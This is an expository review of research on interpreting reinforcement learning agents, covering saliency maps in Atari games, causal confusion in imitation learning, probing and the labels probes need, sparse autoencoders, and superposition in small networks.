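In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim there. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still aim at tunnels where its own play usually creates them.

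In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its route it was. The researchers tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's brightness changed over time in much the same way in each case. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would harm its play.

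The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to identify and avoid those nearby. The researchers first measured this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies.

| Map | Score: correlation between changes in reward and in saliency | Enemy distance and saliency, ordinary play | Enemy distance and saliency, enemies moved |
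|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Jacobian | 0.26 to 0.29 | No correlation reported | No effect reported |

The correlations for the score are weak. Atrey and colleagues call nearly all the correlations for object maps statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant by their own figures. This hardly affects the argument, because even the largest of these accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation.

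In ordinary play, all five enemies tended to be brighter on the perturbation maps when they were closer, as a viewer would have guessed, although the researchers' summary reports no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four and only a weak one remained for the fifth. Perhaps the agent's position on the board had affected both distance and brightness. However, the samples for those four enemies were smaller, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

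Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory rather than explanatory. A map can suggest what to test, but several explanations usually fit the same map. Later experiments support this distinction. Hilton and colleagues had to remove the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature to find out how much it mattered, and Déletang and colleagues identified agent A's reliance on the floor by changing the maze, without using a saliency map.

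### The brake light

The score in Amidar is partly a record of the agent's past actions. Many observations contain such records, and they often predict the next action well because the agent will probably still be doing the same thing a moment later.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain how this can mislead a network. Imagine two networks that learn to drive by copying a person's recorded actions. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

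Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, with five separate 20-frame stretches of braking. A network that brakes exactly when the light was on in the previous frame makes two mistakes per stretch, one on the first frame and one just after the last, so it is right on 99 percent of frames. When the network drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes and there is no human driver to brake first.

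An attribution map for this network would correctly mark the light as important, and removing the light from the recorded frames would confirm that the network depends on it. But neither test would show that the network can't start braking. To see that, a researcher has to know that the light depends on the network's own output.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several standard tasks by adding the previous action to the observation, for instance as a small number in the corner of an Atari screen. Clones given this extra information either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded actions better than ordinary clones did but played worse.

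In a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in a realistic video game, only one of the two networks received the car's past positions.

| Network | Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The network with history predicted the recorded driving better than the one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

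All these networks learned by supervised learning, so the difficulty comes from acting, not from reinforcement learning. Trial and error should help, since an agent that never brakes soon gets poor returns. De Haan and colleagues used this to fix the problem. They trained one network to work with any subset of the input variables, then let it act with different subsets and used the returns to work out which variables to keep. Tens of episodes were enough in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot. In Pong, the discarded variables controlled the printed number but not the ball or paddles.

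The method needs variables that each represent one thing. Mixing MountainCar's variables together made the results worse. Features in a real network may overlap in this way.

Practice doesn't always solve the problem. Agent A in the T-shaped maze learned by reinforcement learning and still followed the floor, because no maze in its training separated the floor from the pill. Results for imitation methods that include practice are mixed. De Haan and colleagues found that one of them, GAIL, overcame the confusion in Hopper after about 1,500 episodes. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), however, GAIL and the other standard methods failed, while a method that plans ahead before each action was more robust. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes similar confusion in networks that learn a reward function from people's preferences, even when they have many comparisons to learn from.

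### Memory inside and outside the network

A recurrent network keeps a record of the past in its hidden state. Schlegel and colleagues discuss designs that feed the previous action directly into the hidden state's update. This helps the agent keep track of where it is but also gives the network the kind of information that misled the clones.

Memory also makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the hidden state at one step. In the notation above, and treating all four functions as smooth, the change one step later is

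Δmₜ = (∂M/∂m + ∂M/∂o · ∂O/∂w · ∂W/∂a · ∂A/∂m) Δmₜ₋₁

The first term is the part of the change that stays inside the network. The long product is the part that leaves through the action, alters the world and returns through the next observation. If the first term is 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the world has no memory of its own, the change grows by 10 percent per step and is about 2.6 times its original size after ten steps. If the researcher feeds the network recorded observations instead, the product drops out and the change shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size over the same ten steps, so the researcher might conclude that the hidden state hardly matters. In games with a few discrete actions, the effect is more abrupt, because a small change may do nothing until it flips one action and the two runs diverge.

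An agent can also store information in its surroundings. Suppose a signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the end. One agent might remember the signal, while another might walk along the left wall after one signal and the right wall after the other. A probe applied to the agents' activations halfway down the corridor would probably find the signal in both, because the second agent can see which wall it is next to. Déletang and colleagues argue that only an intervention can distinguish these strategies. If researchers move each agent to the opposite wall, the one that relies on its position will turn the wrong way.

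Such strategies can make up for a lack of internal memory. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* examined agents that had to respond differently to identical sensory inputs. Agents with memory used it to do this, but agents without memory also succeeded.

Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* that feature visualization is difficult when an agent uses its environment as memory. An unrealistic sequence of images destroys the stored information, and researchers usually can't compute gradients through the real environment. The paper's solution resembles the generative search for single Atari frames, but its model generates whole sequences of play, so researchers can search for ones that, for example, strongly activate a chosen memory unit. The sequences are realistic only to the extent that the model has learned how the environment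 responds.

### What a simulator makes possible

The environment also lets researchers replay a situation with one thing changed, which they can rarely do with photographs or text. Déletang and colleagues add a random seed as an input to all four functions, so a simulated run is exactly repeatable. A researcher can rewind the run to any step, change one object and run it forward again. Every later difference between the two runs is then a result of that change.

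Editing a simulator's state makes some causal questions easier to answer for an agent than for a classifier, but a single edit may change several things that matter. Moving the player in Amidar, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. A recurrent agent may also remember the state from before the edit, and Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly when researchers intervene repeatedly on such agents. Outside simulators, researchers can't exactly rewind a physical robot or a live website.

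Researchers also have to decide what to change. In the T-shaped maze, moving the pill was enough to show that agent A wasn't following it. Researchers needed a second hypothesis to find out that it was following the floor, and Déletang and colleagues warn that this step can be much harder.

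## Where do labels for an agent's concepts come from?

To fit a probe, a researcher needs recorded activations and a correct label for each one. Image datasets often include labels because people added them to train classifiers, and linguists have annotated large amounts of text with parts of speech and sentence structure. An agent's rollouts contain only observations, actions and rewards, with no labels for the frame where an enemy comes within reach or the step where the agent abandons one route for another.

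A researcher with access to the game's state can look up whether an enemy is near, but the evidence for whether the agent has abandoned a route lies inside the network the researcher is trying to interpret. Schlegel and colleagues warned that even the right action at a given moment can be very hard to find. They also list open questions about recurrent agents, including when an agent makes a decision and whether it then sticks to it.

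### Substitutes for labels

For Atari 2600 games, labels can come from the console's memory, which holds the game's state in only 128 bytes. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented copies of the game code to work out what many of the bytes mean. They identified 308 variables in 22 games, such as the position of the ball in Pong and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. Someone has to do this work once for each game, after which every frame can be labelled automatically. The labels cover only what the game's programmer had reason to store, so there is no byte for a concept like "the agent is about to be trapped". The method also doesn't carry over to physical robots, which have no such memory to read labels from.

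*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used the engine Stockfish 8, which scores separate features of a position, to label every position in 100,000 archived games. These labels require little more than computing time, but they exist only because people had already written down what they think matters in chess. AlphaZero's own concepts may be different.

An agent's future actions are the nearest thing to a label for its intentions, and a researcher can collect them just by recording what the agent does next. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) recorded up to 50,000 steps from each of four agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents, MuZero, searches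 through imagined moves before each real one. A network given only MuZero's current state and action was right 40 percent of the time. When it was also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87 percent of the time.

In two of the other agents, which had no explicit search, the hidden activations improved predictions only moderately. Those activations may contain a plan, or they may contain a tidier description of the puzzle that makes the agent's actions easier to predict. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because one of the two agents, IMPALA, was included in the comparison as an example of an agent that does not plan. Chung and colleagues left the question open, and later researchers have probed a Sokoban agent for plans directly. Future actions also depend on what happens before the agent takes them, so a label based on those actions may describe a reaction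 to something the agent had not foreseen.

People can label almost anything visible, but slowly. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani et al., 2024) studies agents that have to identify a set of human concepts before they choose an action. Training such an agent normally takes a label for every state it meets, often millions. At ten seconds each, a million labels would take one person about 2,800 hours. The team trained its agents with 500 or fewer labels in three environments and 5,000 or fewer in two more complex ones.

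Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the method keeps a random sample of them. It then trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the frames on which they disagree. It also spreads the requests throughout training, because an untrained policy stays near the starting point, where only some of the concepts occur.

The labels in the main experiments came from the games' code or memory, not from people, so the results show how many labels a perfect annotator would need to supply. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled effectively in some environments but not in others. An annotator also cannot see an agent's intentions, so someone who looks at a frame and writes "heading for the coin" is guessing at what the probe was meant to detect.

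### Rare events

Suppose 1 episode in 200 ends with the agent falling into a pit, and a researcher wants 1,000 examples of the moment before a fall. Collecting them takes about 200,000 episodes. By comparison, Anand and colleagues fitted each of their probes on 35,000 frames. If an episode lasts 500 steps, 35,000 consecutive frames cover 70 episodes and contain an average of about 0.35 falls. Using the last 20 frames before each fall gives 20 times as many examples, but the frames from each fall are nearly identical.

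The shortage grows as the agent improves. At 1 fall in 20 episodes, the researcher would have needed only 20,000 episodes to collect 1,000 falls. The CoinRun agent from earlier died on a buzzsaw in 0.37 percent of levels, so collecting 1,000 of those deaths would take about 270,000 levels. Training steers an agent away from states that lead to bad outcomes, which are often the ones where people most want to know what the network is doing. The few remaining failures are also atypical of dangerous situations, because whatever normally keeps the agent safe did not work in them.

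Rarity also distorts scores. A probe that always answers "no" would be right about 99.5 percent of these episodes. For this reason, researchers often report the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and R is recall, the share of true cases it finds. The probe that always answers "no" finds none and scores 0. Anand and colleagues avoided nearly constant variables by dropping any with an entropy below 0.6. A yes-or-no variable that is true in 1 frame out of 200 has an entropy of about 0.05 bits, so this cutoff would exclude it.

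Researchers can make rare events more common. Anand and colleagues had a trained PPO agent act at random on a fifth of its steps while they collected frames from it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) moved and rotated objects until a very accurate robot policy failed in 30 percent of its attempts. But a network's activations may be different when researchers create a danger than when the agent gets into one by itself.

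A behavioural clone of a good agent would avoid the same states, so the researcher would still have too few examples of them. The shortage therefore results from the agent acting well, regardless of how it learned to do so.

### Readable because it is in the input

A successful probe may show only that the concept was visible in the input image. Anand and colleagues tested for this by fitting probes to a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. The table gives average F1 scores on frames collected by random play. The last column shows the score of a network trained directly on the labels, which serves as an upper limit.

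| What the probe reads | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's figure | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

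If a probe on a trained agent identified the displays with an F1 of 0.58, it would have found nothing that came from training, but the same score for small objects would be good evidence that training had made a difference.

An untrained layer can still be useful to an agent. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights throughout. Two of three agents trained with the same recipe reached expert level, even though their later layers received only those random features as input. If a concept can be read from an untrained network, training was not needed to make it readable, but the agent may still rely on it.

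Another control is to train a probe on the raw input, which shows how well it can predict the concept without the network. For images this baseline is easy to beat, because a linear probe on pixels can fail even when the object is in plain view. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do by chance or by memorizing its examples. To find out whether the agent uses the concept, a researcher still has to intervene.

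### Predictions and plans in traffic

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, combined a raw-input baseline with an intervention. They studied a model trained by behavioural cloning on recorded traffic, a model trained with PPO in a simulator, and SMART, an existing model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. They labelled each nearby car with which of 64 squares it would be in one to four seconds later, and trained a probe to predict that label.

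Probes on the networks did better than probes on the raw input, but their scores were still low, with F1 below 10 percent for the cloned model. The gain was larger for the PPO model than for the cloned one, although the difference shrank with more training data. Learning from rewards evidently did not make this concept harder to read. The comparison is rough, because the cloned model copied human drivers rather than the PPO agent and received five time steps of input, while the PPO model received one.

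Jeon and colleagues also looked at the seconds before collisions. In the cloned model, the probe's signal for the nearby car became clearly concentrated only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The PPO model showed a similar pattern, but there was much less evidence for it because the model crashed less often. With the most training data, it hit other vehicles in 2.3 percent of validation runs, compared with 7.3 percent for the cloned model. The team left out every square with fewer than 100 collision cases, so more of the PPO model's map was blank.

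For the intervention, the team changed what an early layer carried about another car:

g′ = g + αw

Here g is the layer's activation for that car, w is the probe's direction for a chosen future position, averaged over the time horizons, and α sets the strength. A second probe then decoded the model's own planned path from a later layer. In some scenes, the researchers moved the other car's predicted position into the model's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would recover. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the cloned model, 37 of 58 for the PPO model and 40 of 64 for SMART.

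This is better evidence that the agent uses the information than a readable prediction alone. But a large enough push in any direction may disturb later layers, so the evidence would be stronger if the changes were compared with those from random pushes of the same size. Only 5 of the PPO cases tested recovery. The measured result was also a probe's reading of the plan, not the path the car drove.

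### Finding features first and naming them later

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels during training, but somebody still has to work out what its features mean.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied a sparse autoencoder to a deep Q-network trained on Ms. Pacman. A deep Q-network estimates the return of each possible action. The autoencoder rewrote the 512 units of the network's last hidden layer as 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time, and was trained on 20,000 games played by the finished agent. DuPlessie named features by looking at the frames that activated them and the joystick directions they favoured. The directions were easy to check because only a linear step separates this layer from the output, so each feature always pushes a given action's score the same way.

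Feature 55 was active in about 1 percent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It pushed the agent towards going up or continuing left, and away from turning back. Feature 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life, wherever that happened. This concept may be useful to the agent, because a deep Q-network learns to predict future points and should predict none at that moment. DuPlessie considers it useless, since no action matters by then.

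About 80 percent of the features never fired in 1,000 test games. Some of these may respond to rare situations that the agent did not reach in those games. The dead features also make the live ones fire more often, because 50 features are active at a time and only about 410 are alive. The average live feature fires on roughly 12 percent of frames, and DuPlessie regards features that fire on more than 10 percent as unlikely to be interpretable. Many live features fired far less often than the average, however.

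Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a task whose hidden facts they knew. The agent sees a board of nine objects and puts them into four buckets, one at a time. One of two rules determines which moves are accepted. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under the first rule and bucket 1 under the second. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but the two rules assign every shape to different buckets, so the first accepted or rejected move reveals the rule. The agent, a six-layer transformer, was trained first on scripted examples and then by reinforcement learning.

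The team scored the features against two things it could look up, the shape and the bucket the agent chose. For each shape and each bucket, the team collected every feature that was right at least 80 percent of the time when active. On 10,000 held-out samples, at least one of the collected features was active in 79 percent of the cases with a given shape and in every case with a given bucket.

The bucket result is weaker than it looks. When any of the features collected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance with four buckets. Pooling features can produce a rate this low even if each one is fairly precise. Suppose 20 features are each active on 50 decisions, and the agent chooses the bucket in 40 of them. If the features share many of the decisions where the agent chose the bucket but few of the others, the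 group might cover 200 decisions of each kind. The result is also weaker because the bucket is the agent's own output, and the team had trained the autoencoder to reproduce the agent's action scores as well as its activations.

Some individual features are more informative. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. The move succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was trying out one of the rules. In the example rollouts, the agent switched to the other rule after a rejection, and the active features changed with its moves. But features that only describe a move would also change with it. Tan and colleagues compared features with behaviour and did not edit them to see whether the agent would choose differently. They also acknowledge that their evidence from rollouts is qualitative and limited to two similar rules.

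Ahmed and colleagues required stronger evidence before naming a feature, though their robot policies had learned by imitation. They fixed a list of concepts before looking at any activations. Some describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". The labels came from the simulator or, on a physical robot, from joint sensors and camera images. They used a rule to choose each feature's name on one set of episodes, and kept the name only if it was right at least 90 percent of the time on other episodes. For the robot model OpenVLA, the same rule produced no names when they applied it to single neurons, random directions or an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the model, or when they shuffled the labels.

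The team then held individual features at a high value while the robot acted. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 motion features moved the arm as their names predicted. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Strengthening the feature named for positive x movement cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent, while the share was 48 percent with random features. The feature's name had passed its test on new episodes, but using it to predict the effect of an intervention would have given the wrong direction.

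Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to explain failures. They gave a language model a record of which features had been active, and it wrote a short diagnosis. It put only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures in the right category, about as many as a mechanical rule given the same record. The researchers blame their list of concepts, which distinguishes too few phases of a task. The autoencoder may well have features for the missing phases, but the naming rule can't identify those features without labels for the phases.

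## Are small networks easier or harder to read?

Researchers who want to explain an agent completely often choose a small one because it has fewer weights to account for. But shrinking a network may increase superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in networks with few neurons, where representing some features well leaves less room for others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) goes further and treats a network whose neurons each respond to several things as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. By that reasoning, the larger network would be easier to read.

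### Weights and dimensions

A small network has fewer weights, which limits how much computation there is to explain. But how clearly a researcher can read a single feature depends more on how many features share the dimensions of a layer.

Suppose a layer stores its features along random directions, and a researcher wants to read one feature while ten others, each with a typical size of 1, are also active. The average squared error from the overlap is ten divided by the layer's width. This is about 0.31 for the 32 channels in the CoinRun layer that Hilton and colleagues studied, and about 0.002 for 4,096 dimensions, a common width in language models. Training can find better arrangements than random ones, so these figures only show how quickly this error grows as a layer narrows.

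*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Kong and colleagues split a network's neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, without changing the total number of nonzero weights. On logic tasks, the neurons then responded to fewer unrelated features and the network became more accurate. The gains were largest where each neuron had been representing many features.

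A narrow layer isn't crowded if the task needs few features. The survey also covers a network that forecasts time series. Expanding its dictionary of features changed performance by only 0.2 percent on average, and large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive. According to that study, the network didn't need superposition to forecast well. An agent that plays a simple game may not need it either. Finding units with several meanings in the agent wouldn't show that it needs superposition, because such units also appear in networks with spare capacity.

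There is little direct evidence about agents. The survey's list of work outside language models includes image generators, brain recordings and cell biology, but no agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ahmed and colleagues write that robot policies represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, but they say this as background for their method. The policies they studied were also trained by imitation.

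### How small are agents?

The agents in most interpretability studies are small even by the standards of image classifiers. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of size on Procgen games using agents with 0.6 to 4.8 million weights. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used agents with up to 80 million.

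| Network | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|
| Procgen agents, Garcin and colleagues | 0.6 to 4.8 million |
| InceptionV1, an image classifier | 7 million |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 26 million |
| Scaled-up networks, *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 2.4 to 80 million |
| Pythia-70M, a small language model | 70 million |
| Gemma 2, two language models | 2 and 9 billion |

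Researchers developed feature visualization on classifiers such as InceptionV1, which is not much larger than the biggest Procgen agent. Small size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why feature visualization works so much worse on agents.

Agents have stayed small partly because larger ones often perform worse. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with supervised learning, where adding weights has driven much of the recent progress. It lists ways to address the problem, such as normalizing activations within layers, adding shortcuts between layers, and removing many of the weights during training.

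In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) increased depth the most, training some agents with up to 1,024 layers. Agents that receive a list of measurements instead of an image usually have two to five. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid fell or threw itself towards its goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. These agents learned to reach goals without rewards, by classifying whether a state and a goal came from the same run, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn from occasional rewards.

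Adding layers to a network gives it more weights but doesn't make any layer less crowded. By the team's count, a network with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million weights, and one with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. Even 1,024 layers of 256 units would have only about 67 million. That network would be large to explain, yet each layer would have no more dimensions than a layer in a small agent. Its features might also be spread over many layers, which Hilton and colleagues avoided by making the CoinRun network shallower.

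### Reuse across the screen and over time

Besides using overlapping directions, a network can represent more features with fewer channels by having one convolutional channel mean different things in different parts of the screen, as with the CoinRun feature for coins and speed. This is possible because the fully connected layers after it have a separate weight for each channel at each position. Averaging that channel over the whole screen discards the information needed to tell the two meanings apart.

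A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its hidden state has to hold old and new information in the same units. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues describes experiments in which Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat their inputs after a delay. A network that must repeat three features after four steps has to distinguish 15 combinations of feature and age, because each feature in memory may be any of five ages. With two hidden units, the best networks handled five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with any longer delay. Many of the trained networks learned less orderly solutions.

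The direction that represents a memory can also change from one step to the next. Suppose a hidden state has two units, a signal enters as (1, 0), and the recurrent weights rotate the state by a quarter turn at each step. The signal becomes (0, 1) after one step and (−1, 0) after two. A probe fitted to the first unit when the signal arrives will output 1, then 0, then −1, although the network still holds the full signal.

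Trained networks can do something similar. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) studied networks that had to report the angles of two lines shown one after the other. While a network took in the second line, it moved its memory of the first to a different set of directions, which kept the new input from overwriting that memory. Both tasks have a known correct answer at every step, so the difficulty comes from memory and would affect a supervised recurrent network as much as an agent.

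### One trunk for the policy and the value function

Many PPO agents, including the CoinRun agent, use the same early layers, called the trunk, for both the policy and the value function. This sharing comes from how the agent is trained, since a behavioural clone has no value function.

Garcin and colleagues argue that the policy and value outputs need different information. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. An ideal policy needs only two internal states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The value depends on how many parts are left, which varies from one production run to another. Features that capture only the value can't distinguish a good part from a bad one, so an agent using only those features could do no better than reject every part.

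To see whether trained agents show this difference, the team compared PPO agents that had a shared trunk with agents that had two separate networks, on the 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels each. They measured mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero if knowing X tells you nothing about Y, and it grows as X narrows Y down. After training, they sampled 4,096 steps of play and estimated how much the features revealed about four things. The table shows the change in each estimate when the trunk was split.

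| What the features reveal | Separate policy network | Separate value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy network kept more information about actions and less about the level. Its features also contained almost no information about which observations followed each other, so someone watching them during play might see them switch abruptly from frame to frame. The value network's features identified the level better and tracked the course of the episode much more closely.

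The policy network's information about returns rose by 37 percent, even though it was not trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues found that the observations themselves had become more informative about returns, because the value function had steered the policy towards such observations through the advantage estimates. The policy network extracted almost the same share of the available information with a shared trunk (89 percent) as without one (90 percent). If the researchers had looked only at the network's features, they might have concluded that it had become better at recognizing value, when the main change was in its data.

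The study measured information and did not name the features, so it doesn't show that a separate policy network is easier to interpret. It does suggest caution about shared trunks, because if a probe finds the level's identity in one, perhaps only the value function needs it. Hilton and colleagues judged CoinRun features partly by their effect on the value function, so some of the memorized background features they found may have had little effect on the agent's actions.

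Splitting the trunk also improved performance, and the extra weights alone can't explain the gain, because agents with separate networks did better than agents with a shared trunk and four times as many weights. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that the two parts can need different sizes. Deepening the value-like network helped more in one robot-arm task, while deepening the policy network helped more in a large maze.

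### Which features can safely overlap?

Two features can share a direction with little loss in performance if the network seldom uses both at once. How often it uses both depends on the dataset in a classifier and on the policy in an agent. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence on the policy can lock an agent into a worse one. Several members of the team also worked on the survey.

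The simplest example has two branches, S and E, and three features. At the start of each episode the agent picks a branch, and then two of the three features become active, with random values of mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has to report both values. On S, the active pair is 1 and 3 or 2 and 3, with equal probability. On E, it is 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The reward is a fixed amount, 0 on S and 0.5 on E, minus the squared errors in the two reports.

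The network has only two dimensions. It gives each feature a direction, adds up the active values along their directions, and reads each value back along the same direction. Let g₁₂ be the squared cosine of the angle between the directions of features 1 and 2, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. When both features are active, each value read back includes part of the other, and the expected total error is 2g₁₂. The same holds for the other pairs. S and E each have two equally likely pairs, so the expected error is g₁₃ + g₂₃ on S and g₁₂ + g₁₃ on E.

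If the agent chooses E with probability p, fitting the network to its own experience means minimizing

L(p) = p·g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p)·g₂₃

Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so at least one pair must overlap, and the overlap adds least to the loss when that pair seldom occurs. If an agent always chooses S, then p = 0 and the loss no longer depends on g₁₂. The best solution puts features 1 and 2 on the same line and feature 3 at right angles to them. Every report on S is then exact, and the return is 0.

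Suppose this agent tries E. Half of the time, features 1 and 2 are both active, and the network outputs their sum for each. Each output is wrong by the other feature's value, so the expected error for the pair is 2. The other pair causes no error, so the average error is 1 and the return on E is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the agent had always chosen E and fitted the network to that experience, features 2 and 3 would share a line instead and E would return 0.5.

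| Experience used to fit the network | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

While the network is fitted to S, the estimate that E is worse is correct, so a policy update will make E rarer. Agents often get stuck because they have explored too little or estimated returns badly, but here the returns are exact and the fit is the best possible. The agent would do better on E only after its network had adapted to E, which takes more than a single trial.

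Occasional visits to E don't change the arrangement either. It remains optimal until the agent chooses E about 38 percent of the time. Beyond that, the directions start to shift, and the two branches become equally good at about 44 percent. In this idealized model, an agent that initially chooses E 40 percent of the time drifts back to S, while one that starts at 50 percent moves to E.

### Equal frequencies don't remove the trap

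In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the superposition hypothesis, small trained networks used more superposition as features became rarer. The trap might therefore depend on how often each feature occurs. Feature 1 is active in half of the episodes on S and in all of them on E, so changing branch changes both how often it is active and which features are active with it.

Shi, Han and colleagues removed this difference by using four features in two dimensions. On S, any pair can occur except 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. On E, any pair can occur except 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each feature is active in half of the episodes on either branch. An agent that stays on S can still put 1 and 2 on one line and 3 and 4 on the other without error, but on E those pairs occur half of the time. The average error on E is again 1, enough to outweigh an advantage of 0.5.

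The team fitted networks to two datasets that would look the same to a researcher comparing them one feature at a time, because each feature appeared equally often in both, with the same distribution of values. In the first dataset, 40 percent of the observations came from E, and in the second, 60 percent did. Both networks fitted their own data almost as well as possible. E returned about 0.5 less than S with the first network and about 1.5 more with the second.

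The effect gets weaker as this construction grows. With 2d features in d dimensions, the interference penalty on the avoided branch is only 1/(d − 1). At ten dimensions that is about 0.11, so a branch with an advantage of 0.5 would no longer be trapped. The penalty also falls slightly if the network can read features along different directions from those it stores them in. With noise of variance 0.09, this reduces the penalty in the three-feature example from 1 to about 0.84.

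### Agents trained with PPO

The theory assumes perfect fitting, so Shi, Han and colleagues also trained neural agents on the three-feature task with PPO. These agents had to learn their own features from eight noisy inputs, five of them irrelevant. All the information about the features passed through a bottleneck of either 2 or 64 dimensions, and both versions had the same number of trainable weights. The fixed advantage of E was 0.15, and the agents had to visit each branch at least 5 percent of the time. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

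| Dimensions | Initial probability of E | Runs ending with E below 50% | Average return on E minus S | Average return of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 96 | −0.31 | −0.251 |
| 2 | 86% | 0 | 0.65 | −0.121 |
| 64 | 9.5% | 0 | 0.15 | −0.026 |
| 64 | 86% | 0 | 0.15 | −0.028 |

With two dimensions, the starting preference determined the outcome of nearly every run. In all 96 trapped agents, reports of features 1 and 2 interfered with each other more than reports of features 2 and 3 did. Agents that started with a preference for E showed the reverse pattern. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up preferring E. The number of weights was the same, so this is good evidence that the width of the network's narrowest point matters separately from the network's size.

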